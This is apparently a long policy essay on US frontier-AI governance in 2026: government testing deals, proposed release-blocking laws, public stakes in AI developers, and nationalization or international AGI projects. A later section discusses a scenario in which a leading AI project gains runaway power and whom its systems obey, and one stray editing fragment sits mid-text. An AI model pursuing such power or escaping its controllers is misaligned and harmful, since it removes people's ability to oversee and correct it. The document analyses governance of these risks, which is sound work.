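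The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, since the model was unusually good at hacking. It also infers that OpenAI complied with the government's request because OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, but OpenAI may have shared the government's security concerns, and its public statements don't make its reasons clear. Either way, a request was enough to delay a major product for twelve days. Officials also help decide who gets a model early, which gives them an obvious opportunity for favouritism.

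### Testing agreements and voluntary pledges

CAISI's testing agreements with developers predate the order and show the partnership at its most useful. In one project, CAISI and the Department of Energy worked with Anthropic to find out whether AI models had dangerous knowledge about nuclear weapons. Neither side could easily have done this alone. A company may not recognise a dangerous answer about warheads, because much of what makes it dangerous is classified, and the government cannot examine an unreleased model unless the developer provides it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, favours this kind of voluntary sharing because it needs no new law and gives no agency the power to stop a release.

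The order added classified testing by national security agencies to these arrangements, and the public has since learned less about the results. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its evaluations, citing national security, according to Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reports that a government web page describing CAISI's May agreements had disappeared without explanation even before the order. Officials have good reason to withhold a working method of attack, but their reason for withholding whether a model's safeguards held up is less clear.

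The September accord, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, had no deadlines when Trump and the companies signed it. In early December, the administration's AI task force and the six companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges are still voluntary.

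The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, an international pledge, is looser still. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on November 9, 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

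Voluntary terms have a serious defence. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the September accord in many ways a positive step because it could lead to a standard of self-regulation. A company can also change such a standard quickly if it turns out to be wrong, though the same flexibility lets the company change it when it becomes inconvenient.

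### Who could stop a release

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that voluntary arrangements are no longer enough. On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI published a plan for federal legislation, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out another in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Both plans would make testing compulsory for the most capable models, but they differ on what should happen when a model does badly.

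| | June executive order | OpenAI | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Voluntary | Compulsory for the most capable models, once CAISI has the capacity | Compulsory above a set amount of compute |
| Tester | National security agencies | CAISI | A government agency, or private testers that the government authorises and inspects |
| Main risks | Hacking | Hacking; chemical, biological and nuclear threats; loss of control; AI that speeds up AI development | Hacking; biological weapons; loss of control; automated research that makes the other three worse |
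| Final say on release | The developer | The developer | The government, if the risks are unacceptable |

Suppose a tester finds that a new model can break into the control systems of a power grid, and that its safeguards often fail. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would recommend fixes but could not block the release. The developer could go ahead as long as it published the findings and explained its response. If CAISI missed its legal deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Under Amodei's plan, the government could block the release or withdraw the model, as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

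OpenAI's plan would still penalize companies for breaking its reporting and safety rules, and they would remain liable for severe harm. Federal agencies could not use models that had skipped evaluation. OpenAI wants to avoid a "single institutional gatekeeper", and CAISI could easily become a bottleneck because its budget is small. The plan would also override state laws on the same risks, but only once a national framework was in place.

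But the plan is in tension with OpenAI's own principle that democratic processes, rather than any single company, should decide the pace of AI development. CAISI would inform policymakers, who could then tighten the rules. Until they did, company executives would decide on each release, even those the government's own experts had advised against.

Amodei's plan gives that decision to officials, who could abuse it. Amodei would therefore confine the power to the four risks in the table and wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but the essay does not say how to provide it. It also argues that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and that both need checks on their power. Anthropic asked for a government power to block models in June, the same month that the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's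 own. A law that listed the permitted grounds for blocking a model and guarded against favouritism might protect Anthropic better than those controls.

### Speed, expertise and consent

The first argument for letting specialists settle the terms of these arrangements is that legislatures are slow, a
point Amodei makes. Congress can take several years to pass one law. In the past four years, AI models have gone from hardly being able to program to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies. An early law could also focus on the wrong things. Amodei says that trivial items on a fixed list of safety requirements can easily take up 95% of the compliance work, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. Anthropic has had this problem with its own safety policy, although it can rewrite that policy itself.

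The record since June gives this argument mixed support. The administration finished its testing framework in about 60 days, which Congress would have struggled to match. But the September accord had no deadlines for its first nine weeks, and the auditors still have no date by which to report. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI. These laws mostly require companies to disclose information, which is easier to agree on than a power to block releases, but they show that legislatures can act while the technology is still changing.

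Amodei's essay calls for binding legislation, and Anthropic has published a proposal for it. He doesn't conclude from the slowness of Congress that executives and officials should settle matters themselves. If legislation is slow, that is a reason to start early and to let an agency update the details.

Specialists should judge whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon, but they have no special authority on how much risk the public should accept in exchange for better medicines, or on who should get a powerful model first. Companies also have more AI experts than the government does. Buchanan and Collins report that the Biden administration hired hundreds of AI experts and that many of them have since left or lost their jobs. A deal negotiated by specialists today would therefore rely heavily on company employees. A closer partnership might eventually correct this imbalance,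 but its first terms would reflect it.

The main objection is that the public has not agreed to any of this. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll published in October, found that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

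These answers can be read as evidence both for and against a close partnership. People who think AI is moving too fast might welcome government testing, which can delay a release, but they have less reason to welcome the other half of the bargain, in which the state helps companies build faster. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that on November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centres, which are part of that half, in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Local residents bear the noise and the higher bills while the benefits go elsewhere, so the results don't show that the whole country opposes the bargain. The polls also don't show whether people would rather have Congress, an agency or a court in charge.

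Defenders of partnership can reply that elected officials routinely delegate technical decisions. Members of Congress do not certify aircraft or approve drugs, and an elected president signed the June order and appoints the people who carry it out. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks voters or legislators must approve every test, but it is a weaker defence of the present arrangement, because few people who voted in 2024 could have expected government review of new models when Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's order on AI.

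Delegation to an agency also usually comes with conditions. Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1958 through a public statute that set out its purpose and powers. The agency generally has to publish draft rules for public comment, and airlines can challenge its decisions in court. The testing framework is not based on any such statute, and the people it affects cannot read its text.

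Even a law requiring safety testing does not guarantee that the testing is independent. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft best. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AI testers who depend on a developer's engineers and tools could make the same mistake, so some proposals would make testing independent as well as binding.

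A law of this kind would address much of the worry about speed, because Congress would have to act only once and the agency could then revise its tests as models improved. Until Congress acts, a voluntary deal is probably better than no testing at all. But such a deal might suit the companies and the administration well enough that both stop asking for a law.

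## The case for giving the public a share of AI companies

` text's absence of one, so none needs fixing.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Testing agreements and security pledges don't settle who receives the profits from AI. Most households live mainly on wages, and employers pay wages because they need people's work. If AI does much of that work, money that used to go to employees will go to the owners of companies, chips and models. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* argues that wealth will mostly go to those who "own the robots". Supporters of public ownership conclude that citizens need to own some of these assets too.

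Suppose a company takes in $100 million a year. It pays $60 million to its staff and $25 million to suppliers, and keeps $15 million as profit. It then gives half of its staff's work to an AI system that costs $10 million a year. The wage bill falls to $30 million and profit rises to $35 million. Of the $30 million a year that employees lose, $20 million goes to the company's owners and $10 million to the AI supplier. A former employee who owned shares in both companies would get a little of that back, but most people own few shares or none. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest tenth of American households own almost nine-tenths of the shares that households hold.

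The argument assumes that AI will reduce the overall demand for labour, whereas earlier machines mostly moved people into other jobs. It also assumes that companies will keep the gains. If every firm in an industry adopts the same AI, competition may force them to cut prices, which would pass the gains to customers. Competition from open-weight models, which are only months behind the best closed ones, could also reduce the AI developers' own profits. In that case a stake in the developers would be worth much less than its supporters hope.

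### From a pledge of profits to a government stake

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits, measured relative to world economic output. In their illustrative schedule, a company would owe nothing on profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above 10%.

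With world output at about $120 trillion, a company would owe nothing until its annual profit passed $120 billion. If it made $2.4 trillion in profit, it would owe about $251 billion, or roughly a tenth of that. The money was meant to benefit people everywhere, whereas the later American proposals would pay only Americans.

The clause was attractive while enormous profits seemed unlikely, because a company could expect to give up little by promising a share of them and would gain goodwill immediately. No leading developer signed one, and signing would now have a higher expected cost, because investors value the largest developers as if enormous profits were likely.

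On April 6, 2026, OpenAI instead proposed a public wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens. Bloomberg Government covered the policy paper the same day in *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). According to a summary on corsummit.netlify.app, the fund would be managed nationally, get part of its starting money from AI companies, and invest in both AI firms and other businesses. Investing in both would give citizens some protection if the profits went to companies that use AI rather than those that build it.

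OpenAI described the ideas in its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) as "intentionally early and exploratory". A critic at Tech Policy Press called the paper a "policymercial", or marketing copy presented as policy, citing a section on AI-assisted entrepreneurs that gave the government nothing to do. The proposed wealth fund is more concrete than that section, but OpenAI did not commit to contributing any particular amount.

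President Trump took up the idea in June. He told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner in the industry, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). He also predicted that government stakes would make Americans rich, as Hale (2026) reported in *'It would make 'em rich'*.

At the start of July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. OpenAI suggested that every leading American developer put 5% of its equity into a special investment vehicle, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Discusses Giving Trump Administration 5% Ownership Stake in Company*. The talks had gone on for more than a year and covered stakes of 1% to 5%, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. The shares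 would be a donation, so taxpayers would pay nothing for them.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants a public share ten times as large, and he would make it mandatory. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which he introduced on June 18, would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. A company with other lines of business would have to separate them from its AI business, so that the public got half of the AI part. Seven commissioners would vote the public's shares. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The fund could never sell its shares or bail out an AI company.

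| | Windfall Clause (2020) | OpenAI's fund (April 2026) | OpenAI's reported offer (July 2026) | Sanders's bill (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A rising share of very large profits | No figure | 5% of each leading US developer | 50% of each large AI company |
| Voluntary or compulsory | Voluntary to sign, then binding | Not settled | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Votes | None | Not settled | Not settled | Yes |
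| Who holds the shares | Nobody, since the company pays from profits | A national fund | A special investment vehicle | A federal fund under seven commissioners |
| Who benefits | People worldwide | Every US citizen | The American public | Everyone in the US, through payments and public services |
| What the company gets | Goodwill | Perhaps more public support for AI | Perhaps better relations with the administration | Nothing |
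| Status in December 2026 | No leading developer has signed | A proposal | No announced agreement | Not passed |

None of these plans has taken effect. OpenAI's offer was at a very preliminary stage in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, and would probably need an act of Congress. Only Congress can authorise payments from the federal budget, so an administration that accepted the shares could not distribute the income by itself. It was also unclear whether other developers would join, according to GMA News' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration a 5% stake, FT reports*. In June, Anthropic was not discussing equity with the administration, according to youraireference.pages.dev (2026). Sanders's bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027,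 and would then have to be reintroduced.

Trump remains interested in government stakes in companies. The federal government has acquired stakes in 41 companies during his second term, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. In December, White House officials said to take his talk of a stake in the chip designer Nvidia seriously, as Primack (2026) noted in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*.

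### What each person would get

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, which made a 5% stake worth about $42.6 billion (The Next Web, *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn*, 2026). Divided among 340 million Americans, that is about $125 each. A fund meant to last can spend only part of its value each year. If it paid out 4%, a common rate for endowments, each person would get about $5 a year.

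| Value of OpenAI | Public stake | Value of stake | Per person | Per person per year at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $852 billion | 5% | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 |
| $8.52 trillion | 5% | $426 billion | $1,253 | $50 |
| $852 billion | 50% | $426 billion | $1,253 | $50 |
| $8.52 trillion | 50% | $4.26 trillion | $12,529 | $501 |

Even in the last row, where the public owns half of a company worth ten times as much, the amount is less than 1% of what a typical full-time American worker earns.

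OpenAI's valuation is uncertain. In September, investors offered to value the company at $1.2 trillion, but it wanted $1.5 trillion, according to Dina's *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (2026). By December, OpenAI had lowered its target to $1.25 trillion because too few investors were interested, and had postponed its stock market listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). At a $1.25 trillion valuation, a 5% stake would pay each American about $7 a year.

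Supporters can reply that one company's shares are only a start. Sanders expects his fund's 50% stake in the companies it covers to be worth $7 trillion, which implies that those companies are worth $14 trillion together. A 5% stake in all of them, with a 4% annual payout, would pay each American about $82 a year. Sanders's 50% stake, with the 5% annual payout in his bill, would pay just over $1,000.

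The $1,000 would be hard to deliver. A payout of 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year. Roll Call reported that the fund could not sell shares, so Sanders expects the money to come from dividends. The other shareholders, who would own the other half, would have to receive the same dividends, so the companies would need to pay out $700 billion a year. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit. Fast-growing technology companies usually pay small dividends or none so they can spend the money on growth, and a company that had to pay out 5% of its value every year would build fewer data centres.

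The best argument for a stake despite these small sums is that it works like insurance. The shares should rise in value if AI replaces many workers, which is when people would need the money, and if AI disappoints, the shares lose value but most people still have their jobs. This makes a stake a better hedge than most things a government could buy, though its size still matters. To give every American $10,000 a year, a fund paying out 4% a year would need $85 trillion, about six times the value of all the companies in Sanders's estimate.

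### How new shares shrink an old stake

A shareholder's stake can shrink even while the company prospers. When a company raises money by issuing new shares, the percentage that existing shareholders own falls, which is called dilution. If a fund holds 5 of a company's 100 shares and the company sells 25 new ones to other investors, the fund then holds 5 of 125, or 4%.

If the new investors paid a fair price, the fund's five shares are worth as much as before, because the company now has the investors' cash. But the fund has a smaller claim on the company's future earnings. Shares that a company gives to its employees are worse for the fund, because they bring in no cash.

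One round of fundraising dilutes a stake in a large company only slightly. If OpenAI raised $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5% stake would fall to about 4.9%. But AI developers raise money often. After ten rounds in which new investors each time bought 10% of the enlarged company, the 5% would shrink to about 1.7%. A deal can prevent this by giving the fund free new shares whenever the company issues more, but then the other investors bear all the dilution and will pay less for their shares. The reports of OpenAI's offer mention no such protection.

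Dilution could hurt Sanders's fund more, because the fund is meant to have control as well as income. With exactly half the votes, the commissioners could block any proposal that needed a majority of shareholder votes. If the company then sold new voting shares amounting to 10% of the enlarged total, the public's share would fall from 50% to 45%, and the other shareholders could outvote the commissioners.

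### Sharing income and sharing control

A share usually gives its owner a vote and a claim on profits, but a company can separate the two. Mark Zuckerberg owns about an eighth of Meta but has most of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. A company can also issue shares with no votes.

A non-voting public stake in an AI company would spread income without changing who controls the company. Suppose a developer gives the public 5% of its equity in non-voting shares and then decides to release a model that its own safety staff consider dangerous. The public would get 5% of any profit from the release, but it could not use its shares to stop the release or replace the directors who approved it. Giving the public voting shares instead would change little, since the holders of the other 95% could easily outvote it.

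Sanders considers this the main weakness of OpenAI's approach, and wants the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no". Half the votes could give the public that ability, although shareholders rarely vote on a particular product or round of layoffs. They elect directors, and the directors choose the managers who make those decisions. The commissioners would therefore have to influence a company mainly through its board. At a company like Meta, their influence would also depend on whether the public's shares carried one vote each or ten.

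Sanders's plan would separate income from control in another way, by paying everyone in the country but giving the votes to a seven-member commission. This is the main point of a Washington Examiner article, *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy*. The commission would take some power from executives, but voters would have only an indirect say in how it used that power, through the president and the Senate.

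Income can give people some independence, especially if they own the shares themselves. According to Axios, the stake could go into Trump accounts (the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025), and Anthropic has suggested "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens. A government would find it harder to take back shares from millions of personal accounts than to cut payments from a central fund. Alaska's oil fund has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. People whose income depended on such a fund would have good reason to worry about who controlled it.

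Sanders points to Alaska and Norway as proof that public wealth funds work. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, the blogger Cameron (2026) replies that AI companies are very different from the industries behind those funds. One large difference is that Alaska and Norway already owned the oil and could charge companies for taking it, while investors and employees own the AI developers. Sanders answers that developers built their models from the collective knowledge and creative work of tens of millions of people. This is a serious moral claim on part of the profits, but it does not justify setting the share at half, or giving it only to Americans when people all over the world wrote the training material.

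### Why not tax the companies?

The federal government already taxes corporate profits at 21%. As a way of sharing income, this works much like a non-voting stake, except that no company has to agree to it and no new shares can dilute it. Axios quotes Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, as responding "JUST. TAX. THEM." to OpenAI's offer.

If a developer makes $100 billion in profit before tax, raising its tax rate by five percentage points would bring in $5 billion, or about $15 for each American. A 5% stake would give the public a claim on 5% of the $79 billion left after the existing tax, which is just under $4 billion, or about $12 each. The public would receive that in cash only if the directors paid it out. If they reinvested the profit, the public would have to wait for the shares to rise.

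A stake does have some advantages over a profits tax. It has value even while the company is losing money, when a profits tax would raise nothing. Companies can also lower their tax bills by deducting past losses from later profits or moving profits to countries with lower taxes, but neither removes a shareholder's claim. Sanders tries to get the benefits of both methods with a bill that would make companies pay a tax in shares. The companies would not have to consent, and the bill includes rules against moving abroad to escape the tax.

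OpenAI has proposed higher taxes alongside its fund. Its April paper called for higher capital gains taxes on top earners and for corporate taxes on AI earnings, The Decoder reported. Amodei has suggested that taxes on the relevant companies, or a higher capital gains tax, could pay for long-term income support if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. Donating shares can be faster than raising taxes because a company can do it without waiting for Congress. But OpenAI's offer probably needs Congress too, which removes much of that advantage.

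### What OpenAI might gain

Critics suspect that OpenAI mainly wants political goodwill. The *FT* (2026) reported that OpenAI was trying to "clear political obstacles" by giving the Trump administration a financial interest in its success. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked more like a "political move" than a way to benefit the public. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Ethan Zuckerman (2026) similarly argues that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit.

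OpenAI's shareholders would not need much in return for giving away 5% of the company. They would keep 95%, so they would come out ahead if better relations with the government raised the company's value by more than about 5.3%. A government promise not to delay its models might be worth that much, because OpenAI's main product is access to its latest model. News of the offer broke six days before the White House cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. No public evidence connects the two events, and the stake had been under discussion for over a year, so it is unlikely that OpenAI came up with the idea to get that one model cleared.

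In the Intel deal, officials described political goodwill as something a company gets for its shares. The chipmaker gave the government a 9.9% stake in August 2025, while the administration controlled grants that Congress had intended for the company. According to board papers from a shareholder lawsuit, which Primack describes, a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Intel's board also heard that refusal would have consequences, and that it should consider the benefits of "having a friend in this administration". The papers do not show that anyone pressured OpenAI, which apparently made the first approach in its own case.

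Supporters can answer that the terms a company agrees to matter more than its motives, so a donation that pays citizens is worth having even if the donor also wants to be popular. Government stakes can also gain value. The government's Intel shares rose nearly 400% in less than a year, though other chip stocks rose too. OpenAI also proposed that its competitors give the same percentage. If they all did, none would gain an advantage over the others by giving, which is a good answer to the charge of favouritism between developers. Equal donations would not prevent a favour to the whole industry, such as weaker safety rules, because every developer would gain from it and the government would own part of the companies it regulates.

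The post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that the offer is inadequate because either OpenAI is exaggerating what AI will do and the stake is worth little, or AI will cause so much disruption that 5% cannot cover the damage. The second claim is hard to rebut with the sums above. The first is weaker, because AI could make OpenAI very valuable without putting most people out of work, and the public would gain from a stake that had cost it nothing.

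The supporters' answer would be stronger if the administration had no control over the gift. OpenAI could, for example, put its shares into an independent trust that had to pay every citizen equally, whatever the government did about OpenAI's models. The company would still get some public goodwill, but officials would have less reason to do it favours in return.

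## The cases for keeping the state out and for public control

An independent trust would limit what officials could do with donated shares, but some critics oppose any split of AI companies' ownership between the state and private owners. Free-market critics think the government should own no part of these companies and act only through laws that apply to everyone. Others think private owners have no right to control a technology this powerful and want public institutions to run it.

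### No shares, and the same rules for everyone

*The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, from the free-market think tank R Street, treats a small government stake and a full takeover as "soft" and "hard" versions of the same mistake. R Street predicts that officials who co-own AI companies will end up choosing which firms and technical approaches succeed, and that companies will then work harder to please officials than customers. It also expects the United States to lose ground to other countries, because its lead in computing came from private companies that were free to experiment.

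The most distinctive argument for keeping the state out is that government influence over AI companies could threaten free expression. When the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open, the cost was mostly money. But people use the text and recommendations that AI models produce to decide what to believe, so R Street's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* warns that a government with influence over an AI company can shape public knowledge. Truth on the Market's *Don't Put the Government on the Cap Table* similarly objects to the government owning part of companies that shape what Americans "ask, read, write, and believe".

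Suppose officials dislike how a popular chatbot describes a war. If the government owns part of the developer, an official can raise the matter privately with the directors. The developer adjusts the model, and millions of users get a different account of the war without knowing that anyone intervened. Censoring a newspaper leaves more evidence, because all its readers see the same page.

But officials can apply this pressure without owning shares. R Street itself cites Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. The Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic, which Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) describe, didn't depend on shares either. The free-expression argument is therefore a good reason to limit officials' discretion over individual companies, whether or not it comes from a shareholding.

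R Street would rather have broad taxes and generally applicable regulations, which leave less room for favours. If a law makes every developer report thefts of its models, an official can't easily offer one company an exemption. But someone still has to judge whether a particular model is too dangerous to release. R Street also counts on competition among many models to protect the public, and that protection would weaken if one developer got far ahead.

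R Street's *Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake in OpenAI* also warns that companies partly owned by the government might ask taxpayers to rescue them if an AI bubble bursts.

### Public labs if the markets fail

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders propose nationalizing the two companies only if they "fail in the financial markets". They expect this to happen, though they don't know when, because leading models cost a great deal to train and lose their value within months, and competitors give away models that are nearly as good.

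The government would then split up the companies' work. National laboratories overseen by Congress would develop new models, while the data centres would operate like water or electricity utilities, under local or regional ownership and strict regulation. Executives and investors would get no generous payout, and researchers' pay would follow civil service scales. The labs would train models only on licensed data and take no money from advertisers. They would try to make AI useful to people instead of building AGI to replace them.

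The condition matters, because the same two writers oppose relying on public stakes in successful companies. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, published in Schneier on Security in June, argued, as R Street does, that a government with a share in AI profits would be tempted to remove regulations and suppress competition. The two writers would rather tax the companies, perhaps through their data centres' energy use, and create a "public option", a publicly run AI model that private ones would have to match or beat. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss model that is much more transparent than the leading commercial models but doesn't seriously compete with them on performance.

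So far investors have not rejected Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The shares were offered at $83 and closed at $88.91 on November 20. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. OpenAI has delayed its listing but still hopes for a valuation above $1 trillion.

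Nationalizing a company would be legally easier after it fails. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and compensation for a bankrupt company's shares would be small. The Cato Institute (2026) cites the legal scholar Ilya Somin's view that forcing companies to hand over half their shares, as Senator Sanders proposes, would probably violate the amendment. But if the government nationalizes only companies that fail, it can't use nationalization against a company that becomes so successful that nobody can restrain it.

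### A project that answers to its chief executive or to the state

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers an "intelligence explosion", in which AI that can do AI research improves so quickly that the first project to build AGI gets far ahead of everyone else. The project might then automate nearly the whole economy, build an army and stop rivals from catching up, which would make it a world government in practice. Forethought calls this scenario speculative and accepts that nobody knows how fast or how concentrated such progress would be.

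In a private project, the AI would by default follow the instructions of either the chief executive or the company's governing bodies. Forethought thinks that an AI that obeyed the chief executive would probably lead to autocracy. If it obeyed the governing bodies, the chief executive might still outwit the board, collude with it or start ignoring it. Even if the board kept control, power would rest with the largest shareholders, who are a small part of society. Democracies have far more legitimacy than companies and long experience of governing political power, which companies have never had to do.

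However, a company is easier to restrain by force than a government project. It starts out much weaker than its government, which can monitor it and, if necessary, seize it. Weber defined the state by its monopoly on the legitimate use of force, and a government project would add the most powerful AI to that monopoly. If the project's leaders abused this power, no stronger body inside the country could stop them.

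Forethought therefore sees the risk of an accidental world government as a reason to prefer a project run by several democracies, since the others could resist if one became authoritarian. It does not argue that such a project is best overall. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a possible design, in which the United States holds 52% of the votes and can decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as whom the AI obeys and whether to deploy it, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founding countries, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight, which include Britain, Japan and Germany.

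Forethought had earlier been more sceptical of merging projects. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concluded, with great uncertainty, that one Western project would probably be worse than several. A single project would have no rivals to check its work, so it would depend on internal checks and balances. Its leaders could drop these more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

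### Private companies with owners everywhere

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes keeping AI development in private companies but spreading their ownership across the world. People and governments everywhere could buy shares in the leading AI company or companies, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. The host government, probably the United States, could still block dangerous products, but it would promise not to nationalize the companies or impose punitive taxes on them. To make that promise harder to break, the companies could put some data centres abroad and give other countries keys to a kill switch. Those countries could shut down the data centres only if two-thirds of them acted together.

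Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an American national project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide and 0.96 for a project in which all Americans have equal stakes and nobody else has any. The difference is small, and share ownership is a poor guide to control because some shares can carry more votes than others. In Bostrom's illustration, some carry one vote and others carry 1,000. If a company's founders held one of every 100 shares, with 1,000 votes per share, and the public held the rest, with one vote per share, the founders would have 91% of the votes.

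Anthropic's listing has a similar result. Its seven co-founders jointly own a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They keep that share even if they give away almost all their other stock. The company warns in its prospectus that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Foreigners who buy ordinary shares can profit from the company's success but get almost no say in what it builds.

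Bostrom also expects wealthy and influential shareholders to protect the companies from seizure. The same shareholders would have reason to oppose safety rules that reduced their profits. Algon (2025), in *Open Global Investment*, discusses critics who doubt that even the United States could credibly promise to leave the companies alone. Bostrom replies that strong demand for American bonds shows that investors still trust the country's financial commitments. But repaying a bond is much easier than leaving a company in charge of a technology that could decide a war. Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" and proposes it mainly so that people can compare it with other options.

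### One developer with a year's lead

Suppose an American developer builds a model that can do most AI research and is a year ahead of every rival's. The developer hasn't released the model but is using it to design the next one. Schneier and Sanders would not nationalize such a company, because investors would be eager to fund it. The table therefore tests their public lab by assuming that the government took over the developer after an earlier crash.

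| | R Street | Schneier and Sanders | Forethought | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the developer | A private company under general laws | A national laboratory | Companies under contract to several democracies | A private company with shareholders worldwide |
| Who can command the system | The chief executive | The lab's director, and probably the president | The member governments, through the contractors | The chief executive |
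| Who can refuse | Staff and directors, and regulators if a law applies | Staff, and Congress if it knows enough | Any four founding countries, on major decisions | Staff, directors and the host government, and perhaps a group of other countries |
| Who can remove the person in charge | The directors | Probably the president | Probably the United States, with its 52% of the votes | The directors |

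Companies' existing rules mostly cover the release of models. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designated substitute decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but a safety committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can halt it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Anthropic's prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say. The power to block releases would do little here, because the developer is extending its lead by using the model internally.

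Directors may also struggle to remove a chief executive. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Most of the directors who had fired him left. OpenAI's nonprofit can now appoint and remove all the company's directors, though many people sit on both boards. At Anthropic, an independent trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, but Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

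A year's lead in AI could make it even harder for directors to remove a chief executive, who would no longer need the staff's support if AI did most of the work. The directors would also have to make sure that the AI systems obeyed the new chief executive and not the old one.

The public lab has more legitimacy, but problems with it take longer to correct. Voters can replace a president only every four years, and by then a one-year lead might have become permanent. Congress could cut the lab's funding only if enough members knew what the lab was doing. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman, then vice president, learned of it only after Franklin Roosevelt died.

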